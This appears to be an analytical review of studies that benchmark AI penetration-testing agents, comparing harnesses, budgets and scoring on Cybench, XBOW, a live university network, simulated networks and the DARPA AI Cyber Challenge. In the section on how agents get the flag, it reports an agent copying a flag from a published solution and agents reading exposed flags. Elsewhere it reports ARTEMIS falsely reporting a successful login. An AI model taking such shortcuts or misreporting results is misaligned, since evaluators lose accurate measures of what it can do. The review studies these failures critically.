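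The experiment's rules put the central planner at a disadvantage. The planner listed several suspected flaws, but its specialist tested only the first, whereas the single agent worked through its whole list. The result shows that committing to one guess hurts performance, but it is weaker evidence about planners that can change course, such as the one in PentestGPT V2.

Access to source code mattered more than any of these arrangements. Agents confirmed 67.0% of flaws with it and 32.7% without it. The benefit of running three separate agents was 20 points without source code (95% confidence interval 8 to 33) and 7 points with it (0 to 15). Extra attempts seem to help more when an agent has less information.

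In 49 runs, the agent named the right kind of flaw but could not demonstrate it. All 49 involved the same four compiled programs, and no arrangement confirmed the flaw in any of them. The experiment's method of confirming flaws may be at fault, in which case the scores understate what every arrangement found.

### One model in five harnesses

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, alias2-mini, in five harnesses on 33 Cybench tasks. Most of them work at Alias Robotics, which sells security AI and developed both the model and one of the harnesses, CAI. They chose a model of middling ability because a stronger one would solve the easier tasks in any harness. They ran each task once in each harness.

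| Harness | Kind | Tasks solved | Commands run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General | 15 | 8,370 | $5,122 |
| Codex | General | 15 | 3,437 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | General | 10 | 3,114 | $970 |
| GCAI | Purpose-built | 10 | 9,734 | $1,279 |
| CAI | Purpose-built | 7 | 386 | $727 |

The purpose-built harnesses did no better than the general ones. GCAI, a small program derived from CAI, only tied with the weakest coding agent, even though an AI system had repeatedly rewritten it to improve its score on Cybench tasks. CAI came last, and commercial interest can hardly explain that, since the company developed CAI.

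However, CAI had much tighter limits than the others, stopping after 100 turns or $10. In an appendix that lists costs for each task, 11 of CAI's 33 runs ended between $9.41 and $9.87, so the cap probably cut them short, while Claude Code spent more than $100 on each of seven tasks. Because the budgets differed so much, the comparison does not measure the harness effect, and CAI might have solved more tasks with the same budget as the others.

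The paper's figures also conflict. The main table gives CAI an average cost of $22 per task, more than a $10 cap would allow. An appendix lists 20 solved tasks for Codex, 19 for CAI, 18 for Claude Code and 17 for GCAI, which would put CAI second. The main results come from runs made after the anti-cheating measures were fixed, so the appendix may include older runs. CAI's low score is weak evidence until CAI is rerun with equal limits.

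#### Whether the harnesses helped each other

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then ran Claude Code, Codex, GCAI and CAI side by side on each task and stopped when one found the flag. The four solved 17 tasks without communicating and 19 when they could share notes in a common file. The authors conclude that the best harness is a combination of different ones.

That conclusion depends on very few tasks. The paper lists five tasks gained through sharing, and CAI accounts for three of them. But CAI neither read nor wrote any notes, so the shared file can't have helped it directly. It had failed those three when it ran alone, and in the shared run it solved each within five minutes. The most likely explanation for these three gains is ordinary variation between runs.

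The list does not match the totals either. It includes one lost task, but five gains and a net gain of two would require three losses. With three losses, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 73% of the time. Even with one loss, the figure would be 22%.

Repeated attempts are a better baseline for the combination of harnesses than a single attempt. In earlier tests by the company, which used different limits, alias2-mini solved 16 of the same 33 tasks with three attempts at each. Four different harnesses without communication solved 17. Using different harnesses may therefore solve about one more task than repeated attempts, but the experiment is too small to show even that reliably.

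### Whether the effect carries over to another model

Most of these experiments use only one or two models, so it matters whether a harness helps different models equally. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this on nine benchmarks with 29,923 agent runs. For each, they estimated whether two harnesses would rank the same models in a similar order. With enough tasks, their coefficient is roughly:

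**reliability across harnesses = V(model) / (V(model) + V(match))**

V(model) is the variance between models after averaging over harnesses. V(match) is the variance from some models doing especially well or badly in particular harnesses. A harness that adds ten points to every model leaves the coefficient unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. A low coefficient means the harness effect depends on the model.

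The coefficient was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing research results, and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing. A coefficient of 0.151 means that V(match) is more than five times V(model). On such a benchmark, a harness effect measured with one model would be a poor guide to the effect with another.

These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval is 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web. These intervals do not overlap, so benchmarks probably differ in this respect, but none of the nine benchmarks tests hacking.

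Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT V2 beat PentestAgent on the XBOW puzzles by 24 points with GPT-5.2, 31 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 with Gemini 3 Pro, all with extended reasoning. The gaps are fairly consistent, which suggests that at least this difference does not depend on one model. However, all three models belong to roughly the same generation, and a much stronger model could reduce the gap by solving nearly everything with either agent.

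Testers would learn more by running additional models and harnesses on existing tasks than by adding more tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Two harnesses with equal totals may also solve different tasks, although Claude Code and Codex had 14 of their 15 solved tasks in common in the CSI study.

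### How a spending limit changes the comparison

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) kept the harness fixed and varied the budget. It ran several models on 39 Cybench tasks, three times each, in a simple loop with a command line and Python. Most models could spend up to $2.10 per attempt. The study then replayed the records and counted every attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

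| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points (4.3 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points (0.0 to 6.0) |

The larger budget improved Claude Opus 4.8's results by about twice MAPTA's lead over Codex on the XBOW puzzles. A difference in budget could therefore look like a large harness effect with this model, but is unlikely to with GPT-5.5. Some models refused part of the work, and because refusals count as failures, their scores understate what they can do.

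The replay may exaggerate the effect of a tight budget because the agents did not know their limit. An agent that knew it had only $0.80 might have tried the most promising idea sooner. A harness that tracks spending and drops hopeless attempts could also do better under such a limit. In the tests by Dhakal and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5 spent an average of $0.15 on puzzles it solved and $0.51 on puzzles it failed, so deciding better when to stop could save a lot of money.

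Comparing the Cybench results with the CSI study also shows that the model made far more difference than the harness. GPT-5.5 in a plain loop solved 94% of the Cybench tasks, at $1.16 per solved task. In the CSI study, the four harnesses that shared notes solved 58% of a slightly smaller set, at $288 per solved task.

### How agents get the flag

A higher score is an improvement only if the agent solved the task as intended. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 tasks from four CTF collections. They reconstructed each attempt step by step, then looked for the first real attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the attack came first, they treated the flag as the result of an exploit.

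The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Of these, 72.9% followed an actual attack. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the answer by reasoning, which is legitimate in some puzzles. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. They included 151 flags that the task had left where an agent could read them and 17 that came from memory or from looking up a solution.

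AI models made most of these judgements, so some are probably wrong. Security researchers reviewed a sample of 92 without seeing the AI verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that there was a real exploit and 86.7% of the verdicts that there wasn't. Errors at that rate would change the percentages somewhat, but the problem would remain.

The share of unsupported flags was highest on Cybench, at 31.0%, and lowest on CTFTiny, at 8.6%. CTFTiny is a set of 50 tasks that Shao, Rani and colleagues selected from a larger collection for *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025). If the Cybench rate applied to the CSI study, about six of the 19 flags found with shared notes would be unsupported, three times the net gain from sharing. The true number may be lower, because that study removed exposed flags from the targets before each run.

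In one case, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target because of a network fault, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it. The same task appears in the CSI study, where CAI was the only one of the four main harnesses to solve it. There is no evidence that CAI also copied the flag from a published solution, but the study's two measures against cheating only hid flags on the target machine and would not have stopped an agent from reading a solution online.

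Shortcuts can distort a harness comparison even when the model stays fixed. A harness with web search can find published solutions, and one that searches files thoroughly will find more exposed flags. Either would raise the score without making the agent better at attacking. Milner and colleagues used only one harness, the multi-agent system D-CIPHER, so their results do not show how much shortcuts affect comparisons between harnesses. When they counted only flags that followed an attack, every model's score fell by 17% to 23% and the order of the models changed, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the two rankings. Rankings of harnesses could change in the same way.

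The random flags in the XBOW experiment would stop an agent from passing by copying a flag from memory or a published solution, but they would not help if the puzzle itself exposed the flag.

### Large and noisy targets

A CTF always has something to find, usually by one intended route. Deng and colleagues point out that a real system may have no exploitable vulnerability, or may need a broad search across many possible entry points. An agent can safely keep working on a CTF puzzle until its budget runs out, but on a real target, deciding when to give up and move on is a large part of the job. A harness that does this well gets little credit for it in a CTF.

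CTFs also reveal little about the value of a validator, since capturing the flag already confirms that an attack worked. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) compared an offensive agent with and without a stage that checks findings before reporting them. Both versions repeatedly found several of the same main types of vulnerability. The experiment was designed to measure which findings the agent reports and how many are correct, which a flag count does not show.

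Target size is another problem. The programs that David and Gervais used in their main experiment had 15 to 44 lines of code. They also built two larger targets of more than 10,000 lines each, but gave the agent all the source code in its first prompt. An agent that can read everything at once does not have to choose which part of a system to examine first, so a harness that divides a large target among several agents has little advantage there.

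Long histories also reduce accuracy. In a controlled test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. Short puzzles rarely fill the window that far, but an agent that spends many hours on a company network will fill it repeatedly, so memory stores and summaries could help much more there than they do on XBOW. Results on GOAD give some support for this, but GOAD has only five machines, and all of them are part of the exercise. On a real network, most machines are no use to an attacker, and the agent has to find out which ones matter.

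## A trial on a live university network

In 2025, Lin and colleagues at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI had ten cybersecurity professionals and several agents try to find and exploit weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (separately addressed sections). The networks were in everyday use, and the researchers had not added or removed any machines.

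The professionals and the agents worked from identical Kali Linux machines. Each professional received $2,000 and could actively work for up to ten hours over four days. A researcher watched every agent run and could stop it at any time. The university's IT staff knew about the trial and let through some actions they would normally have blocked, so the trial did not test whether an agent could stay hidden.

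### How ARTEMIS works

ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, begins by writing a long, nested to-do list, which a supervisor then works through. The supervisor can start sub-agents, send them follow-up questions, read their logs and shut them down, and it keeps searchable notes. When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor can send a sub-agent to investigate while other work continues. In the trial, up to eight sub-agents ran at once, and the average was 2.8.

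ARTEMIS's sub-agents are modified copies of Codex, so comparing ARTEMIS with Codex when both use GPT-5 mainly tests the orchestration and verification that ARTEMIS adds. The module that writes each sub-agent's instructions also suggests tools and specifies which targets are off limits.

Coding agents tend to stop early or check back with the user. ARTEMIS starts another session whenever its supervisor decides it has finished. Lin and colleagues ran it this way for 16 hours, but scored only the first ten hours to match the professionals' time.

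Every finding goes to the triage module before submission. The module reproduces flaws, rejects duplicates and anything out of scope, rates severity and writes the reports. If it rejects a finding, it sends the supervisor the reason.

### How findings earned points

Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding by how difficult it was and how much damage the flaw could do:

**points = technical complexity + severity weight**

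Technical complexity depends on how difficult the flaw is to detect (D) and to exploit (E), each rated from 1 to 10. It is D + E if the participant exploited the flaw, and D − 0.2 × E if the participant only confirmed that it exists. The severity weight is 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational.

A device that still accepts its factory password, for example, had D = 3 and E = 3 and counted as critical, so it earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. A low-severity flaw with D = 2 and E = 8 earned 12 points if exploited but 2.4 if only confirmed. Penetration testers normally go for easy flaws first, but the researchers rewarded difficulty because they wanted to measure technical skill. That choice may favour a system designed for complex attacks.

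### GPT-5 in three harnesses

Three harnesses ran GPT-5 and produced findings. CyAgent is the simple single-agent loop that comes with Cybench.

| Harness | Model | Severity | Complexity | Total score | Valid reports | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 10 hours scored |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 (57%) | Under 20 minutes |
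| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 (80%) | Under 2 hours |
| ARTEMIS | Several | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 10 hours scored |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 | 4 of 7 (57%) | Under 2 hours |

Some other systems declined the task, so their scores of zero do not measure ability.

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS beat five of the ten professionals, Codex beat two and CyAgent beat none. Lin and colleagues attribute the differences in the three agents' scores to the harness. ARTEMIS led Codex by 14.6 points, while Codex led CyAgent by 19.2. As on the XBOW puzzles, the measured effect of the harness depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

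The 14.6-point lead over Codex is also roughly the value of a single finding. Two of ARTEMIS's six valid findings were factory passwords on two generations of the same Dell server-management device, worth 14 points each. If the judges had counted them as one, ARTEMIS would have scored 39.2, only 0.6 points ahead of Codex. Counting them separately is reasonable, since each gave control of a different machine, and the judges did the same for a professional who reported outdated software on three generations of the device. But the measured size of the harness effect should not depend so heavily on one scoring decision.

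Most of the lead comes from the complexity score. On severity alone, ARTEMIS led Codex by 29 to 26, the value of one medium-severity flaw. Codex seems to have found two critical flaws, as many as ARTEMIS did. (An appendix lists Codex's findings under an unexplained label, but they add up exactly to its score.)

CyAgent's low score is easier to interpret, because all four of its valid findings were medium severity and, judging by its points, it exploited only one. Lin and colleagues found that the simpler harnesses mostly reported the kind of flaw a scanner would flag, while ARTEMIS went on to exploit harder ones.

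#### Accuracy

The triage module did not give ARTEMIS an advantage in accuracy. With GPT-5, 55% of its reports were valid, compared with 57% for Codex and 80% for CyAgent, neither of which has a separate validator. Of the five ARTEMIS reports that were rejected, four were invalid and one was a duplicate. Eight of the ten professionals had no rejected reports.

In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned "200 OK", a standard code for a successful request. The login had failed, and the server had redirected ARTEMIS to the login page. A person looking at a browser would have seen this at once. The triage module is supposed to catch such mistakes by reproducing the result, but it will repeat them if it accepts the same misleading signal.

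Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) describes a review of 111 studies by researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. The researchers found that agents often treat plausible output as proof that an action worked, and they advise against having the same model carry out an action and judge whether it succeeded.

The triage module may still have helped. Lin and colleagues did not run ARTEMIS without it, and the proportion of valid reports might have been lower if they had. ARTEMIS also kept searching for hours after Codex had stopped, and its later reports may be less reliable because it had already found the obvious flaws. Each run produced only 5 to 11 reports, so the percentages are very imprecise.

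### One run each, and very different running times

Each configuration ran once, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for proper statistical tests. If the number of valid findings per run follows a Poisson distribution, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 3. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 had two more valid findings than Codex, a difference that chance could easily explain.

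Results on this network also seem to vary a lot. The professionals made 69 valid reports covering 49 different flaws, and most of those flaws were each found by only one or two people. An agent that started in a different part of the network could have found very different flaws.

A follow-up experiment gives some idea of how much luck matters. Lin and colleagues took four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. For each flaw, they ran the GPT-5 version once at each of five hint levels, with a two-hour limit. ARTEMIS found the target flaw in 8 of the 20 runs, and found each flaw at least once. More detailed hints did not always help. ARTEMIS found a flaw in a remote-control console when told only which machine to look at, but missed it when given the most detailed hint.

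Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS is held back mainly by failing to find flaws, since it can usually exploit them when told what to look for. That seems right for these four. It also suggests that extra runs would be useful, because they might find different flaws.

Codex did not get those extra runs. It stopped in under 20 minutes, so it could have run about 30 times in the ten hours for which ARTEMIS was scored. To match ARTEMIS's score, the extra runs would have needed to add only 14.6 points' worth of new findings in total. Later runs would repeat many earlier findings, but the professionals' results suggest that there was plenty left to find.

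On the other hand, the ability to keep going is part of what ARTEMIS adds, since Codex on its own stops after 20 minutes on this task. The trial therefore compares the harnesses as installed, which is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure the harness effect at equal budget. A better baseline would be Codex in a simple loop that saves its notes and restarts it until ten hours have passed. If that scored about 53 points, the supervisor and specialised instructions would have added little.

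ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost $18.21 an hour, or about $30 per valid finding over the ten scored hours if spending was steady. Lin and colleagues compare the hourly cost with about $60 an hour for a professional penetration tester, but the $18.21 covers only model use and leaves out the cost of the people who watched every run.

Lin and colleagues designed ARTEMIS and also ran the trial, so they chose the scoring rule and knew the network. According to an appendix, they designed a second version of the harness after studying how one of the best professionals had worked. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS had an advantage over Codex and CyAgent because its design drew on knowledge of this target. The code is public, so others can test it elsewhere.

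### The version with several models

The other ARTEMIS configuration scored 95.2 points and came second, behind one professional with 111.4. It switched between five supervisor models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. The study's headline claim that ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professionals is based on this result, which has no baseline using the same models.

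Lin and colleagues attribute the mixed version's 42-point lead over the GPT-5 version to the models, particularly to a difference in security knowledge between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Their other results give this explanation little support. In CyAgent, Sonnet 4 scored only 4.2 points more than GPT-5 on the same network, and on Cybench it scored 35% to GPT-5's 45.9%. The supervisor models, mixing models in one run, or chance could each explain part of the lead. The mixed version cost $59 an hour, more than three times as much as the GPT-5 version.

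Its reports were also more accurate, with 9 of 11 valid compared with 6 of 11. A gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 36% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so it does not show that one version's validator worked better.

### The same harness on Cybench

Lin and colleagues also ran ARTEMIS with GPT-5 on Cybench, where it solved 48.6% of the tasks. CyAgent with GPT-5 solved 45.9%.

ARTEMIS almost certainly solved just one more task than CyAgent. Cybench has 40 tasks, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 40. Both fit a set of 37, with 18 tasks solved by ARTEMIS and 17 by CyAgent. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports results on 37 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems with the other three, so Lin and colleagues may have left out the same ones. They attribute the difference to chance.

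On the live network, the same two harnesses with the same model scored 53.2 and 19.4. Lin and colleagues expected this contrast. They think ARTEMIS gives a model no new security knowledge but helps it plan and keep track of work, which matters little on a short puzzle with one target. The explanation is plausible and agrees with the PentestGPT V2 results, where memory and planning seemed to help more on longer attacks. But each harness ran only once on the network, and the difference in running time could explain some of the contrast.

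### What the tools could not reach

Two findings from the trial concern tools more than orchestration. Eight of the ten professionals found the flaw in the remote-control console, which gave access to Windows machines through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which works through a command line, struggled with that interface. It reported some minor problems with the console, then moved on.

The command line also helped ARTEMIS once. Six professionals found a flaw in a Dell management device that had a modern web page. According to Lin and colleagues, none of them found the same flaw in an older device, because current browsers refused to load its page. Both versions of ARTEMIS could still reach that device. Codex has a command line too, so this advantage does not come from specialisation. A harness with good browser control could probably have found both flaws.

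### Incalmo: high-level goals turned into commands

Incalmo, another purpose-built system in the trial, had a much stronger record on simulated networks. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Incalmo* as a layer between the model and the network.

In Incalmo, the model chooses among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. The researchers' prewritten software then turns that task into commands. Other parts of Incalmo keep a map of the network and a list of possible routes through it, so the model does not have to track them.

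The early results came from ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, one of them modelled on the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Anthropic, which worked with Carnegie Mellon on Incalmo, reported that models using Incalmo fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, the only success by any of the six models was the theft of a single file.

Singer and colleagues later expanded the test to 40 networks. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 both in Incalmo and in a plain command-line harness, whose prompt was written with an expert's help. Each harness had five attempts per network and 75 minutes per attempt. Claude captured at least one critical asset, such as a key machine or database, in 37 networks with Incalmo and in 3 with the plain harness. With the same model, tasks and time limit, the harness made a difference of 85 percentage points, about nine times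 MAPTA's lead over Codex on the XBOW puzzles.

Capturing one asset in one of five attempts is a lenient standard, although Incalmo captured at least one in all five attempts on 28 networks. It captured every critical asset on only nine networks. The plain harness was also a weaker baseline than a modern coding agent that summarises its history, since Singer and colleagues found that long, cluttered histories were one reason simple harnesses failed.

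Their ablations suggest that the system's success depended largely on the ready-made software. When they replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller actions, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. When they removed the model's access to the map and the list of routes, it succeeded on only one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. In another test on three networks, they replaced all the ready-made task software with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the system failed on all three.

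Incalmo produced no findings on the university network. Lin and colleagues report that it stalled during early reconnaissance, and they blame its rigid task structure. Anthropic had already warned that some of Incalmo's tools were built for particular simulations, and that real networks would need new ones. The university network was also 160 times the size of the largest simulated one.

However, this was a single run, and Incalmo used GPT-5, which Singer and colleagues had been unable to test. The failure shows that a harness's large effect on simulated networks may not carry over to a real one, but it is weak evidence about how Incalmo would have done if it had been adapted to the university's network.

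### Newer models without the toolkit

Anthropic stopped using Incalmo when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on nine of the simulated networks in 2025. The model had only a command line and the standard tools in Kali Linux. Anthropic's models had some success on four networks and none on the other five. The company concluded that specialised harnesses become less necessary as models improve.

Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes a later post in which Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 could steal all the simulated personal data in the Equifax network with ordinary tools, by recognising a well-known flaw and writing the attack from memory. In a more cautious supplement to the post, Anthropic says that the model succeeded in two of five attempts on that network and still could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks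 without Incalmo.

Sonnet 4.5 made Incalmo unnecessary on some networks, but far from all. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview, a stronger model, has since completed both of AISI's ranges. It used the institute's simple harness. Those ranges are different networks, so the result does not show how much Incalmo would help Mythos Preview on Incalmo's own 40 networks.

For weaker models, a harness may still make a very large difference. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models without supporting software on a defended corporate network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos scored 80, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and placed 15th. With an attack harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos.

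The Next Web treats this as a 67-point gap that the harness closed, but it gives no score for Sonnet 5 with the harness and no budget for either run. The models also had less support in the main test than an ordinary coding agent provides, so Codex or Claude Code might have produced some of the same improvement. Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so it has an interest in making them look easy. Even so, four models, including Mythos, gained full control of the network without any harness of this kind.

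## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, tested entrants on finding and repairing bugs in source code, whereas the agents in the university trial and on the simulated networks tried to break into machines. The results are still relevant to offensive security because an attacker also has to find a bug before exploiting it. However, no entrant attacked a live system or had to turn a crash into a working attack.

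Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the 2025 final. Each finalist had built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), which finds and repairs vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, these systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had up to $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for language models.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the most detailed account of the final. They studied the code of all seven systems and the organisers' database of results, then compared the systems with much simpler tools. Many of the researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, and others belonged to two other teams or to the organisers.

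### Rules and points

The organisers chose 24 open-source projects written in C or Java, from a small photo-metadata library to the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. They planted 63 bugs in them, most written by hand so that they could not have appeared in the models' training data.

The final had 48 scored challenges. In 16, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, it received a recent code change and had six hours to look for bugs that the change had introduced. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its own system, the systems had no internet access apart from approved language models and what they needed to build software. Every scored project came with fuzz targets, so the systems did not have to write any.

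| Submission | Points | What it had to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability (PoV) | 1 to 2 | An input that makes the program fail observably |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A fix that removes the bug and keeps the program working |
| Verdict on a bug report | 0.5 to 1 | A judgement on whether a static analyser's report is valid |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | Submissions about the same bug, correctly matched |

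Patches and proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) earned full points at the start of the time window and half at the end. A bug found and fixed immediately was worth up to 15 points, with 2 for the PoV, 6 for the patch and up to 7 for pairing them correctly, so the ranking depended much more on fixing bugs than on finding them.

Wrong submissions also reduced a system's score. A system lost almost none of its points for a challenge if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% if 50% were correct, and 13% if 40% were correct.

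### Two ways of finding bugs

One of the two bug-finding pipelines starts from a conventional fuzzer. Before the final, five teams collected sample inputs from public sources or earlier fuzzing. When a challenge began, a model read the code of the fuzz target, identified the kind of input it accepted and, in most systems, wrote a Python script to generate examples. Many copies of the fuzzer then ran in parallel, starting from these examples.

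Fuzzers get stuck at conditions that random changes to an input almost never satisfy, such as a check for text in a particular pattern. Four teams had a model read the code where the fuzzer was stuck and write an input that would satisfy the condition.

The other pipeline starts from the source code. Models list places that might contain a bug, often with the help of static analysers (programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it). A filter then removes the least likely candidates. RoboDuck, for example, measures confidence by the probability that a model assigns to its own answer.

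Next, an agent writes an input for each remaining candidate, runs the program on it, reads the logs or debugger output, and revises the input until the program fails or the agent stops trying. Three systems split this job between one agent that gets the program to reach the suspected code and another that makes it fail there.

Five teams used both pipelines and connected them by passing the model-written inputs to the fuzzer. They included inputs that had failed to cause a crash, because an input that reaches the right function is still a good starting point for random changes. Three of these teams also told the agents which code the fuzzer had already reached.

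Whichever pipeline produces the input, the check is to run the program on it and see whether the program fails. A sanitizer, a checker built into the test version of the program, stops the program when it does something unsafe, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. This check is much more reliable than the one ARTEMIS's triage module could make on the university network, where a redirected login looked like a successful one.

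### From a crash to a patch

A PoV is also useful for testing a repair. All seven systems used some version of this loop:

1. A model reads the crash report and the surrounding code to work out the cause. Four systems have a separate component for this.
2. A model writes a patch.
3. The system rebuilds the program and runs the PoV again. If the build breaks or the program still fails, the model gets the error and tries again.
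4. The system runs the project's own tests to check that the program still works. BugBuster skipped this step.
5. The system checks whether the new patch duplicates an earlier one, then submits it.

Most systems ran a patch against additional PoVs before submitting it, since a patch can stop one crashing input and miss another that triggers the same bug. The organisers tested each patch against the PoVs from every team. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Atlantis's patching agents, reports that the organisers also checked patches by hand after the competition.

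Three systems, including RoboDuck, could also submit patches for suspected bugs without a PoV. This helps when a bug is easy to see but hard to trigger, though it removes the best test of whether the patch works. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes before submitting such a patch.

### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

The top three systems followed quite different design principles. Team Atlanta built Atlantis as an ensemble and included any technique that could contribute something the others did not. It has several independent bug-finding modules that share inputs, and eight patching agents, including the ordinary coding agents Aider and SWE-agent. Atlantis stops working on a bug as soon as one of the patching agents produces a valid patch.

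Buttercup, from the security firm Trail of Bits, follows a fixed workflow designed by experts. It uses language models only for tasks that conventional tools handle poorly. It avoids the most expensive reasoning models, on the theory that a mid-tier model is enough when the problem is divided well. Four agents handle patching in sequence. One finds the cause of the vulnerability, one chooses a strategy, one writes the patch and one analyses failures.

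Theori's RoboDuck gives its models the most freedom. It is organised around a list of suspected bugs. Agents draw up and filter this list, then use it to write PoVs and patches and to judge bug reports.

| System (team) | Score | PoVs accepted | Patches accepted | Computing | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
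| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain) | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,100 | $600 |

The accepted counts exclude duplicates and are calculated from the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report. For Buttercup, they match Trail of Bits' (2025) own count of 28 vulnerabilities and 19 patches.

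BugBuster's results show that the final score is a poor measure of bug-finding. The system is mainly a conventional fuzzer and uses models only as helpers, at a cost of $1,100. It still had the second-highest number of accepted proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), but finished sixth overall.

### Counting the bugs and the costs

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 planted bugs and patched 43. It first gave the number of planted bugs as 70, but the organisers later corrected this to 63, which raises the share found from 77% to 86%. The 43 patched bugs are 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. DARPA's text mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the bugs identified.

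The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the announcement, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports 27 candidate issues, all of which outside engineers reproduced. The totals probably rose because people were still sorting through the crashes after the announcement.

Not all of these bugs were security flaws. Woeste notes that one project, Apache POI, tells its users to expect any kind of error when processing a document, so the project does not count such errors as vulnerabilities. Of the 15 real Java bugs that Zhang and colleagues list, 14 made a program run out of memory or stack space.

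DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per competition task but does not define a task. This cannot be the cost of a successful find or repair, because the seven teams spent about $355,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each planted bug found, although several teams often paid to find the same bug. Atlantis spent about $3,300 per accepted patch, and RoboDuck spent about $1,600. If the $152 average covers all spending, there were more than 2,300 tasks.

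The teams spent 22% of their money on language models and the rest on computing, so comparing these systems by tokens alone would leave out most of the spending.

### Why reliability decided the ranking

Atlantis scored in all seven phases of the final. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, but Buttercup's score levelled off after the third phase and RoboDuck's after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the gap in scores.

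A single challenge, Wireshark, most likely caused both failures. Its 47 fuzz targets take up about 20.9 GB each once compiled, or roughly 1 TB in total, which can crash a system that does not manage its disk space well. This is an inference, because the teams uploaded only part of their logs.

Other systems failed in different ways. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission code, and Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly. Even Atlantis failed silently on every challenge based on Apache POI.

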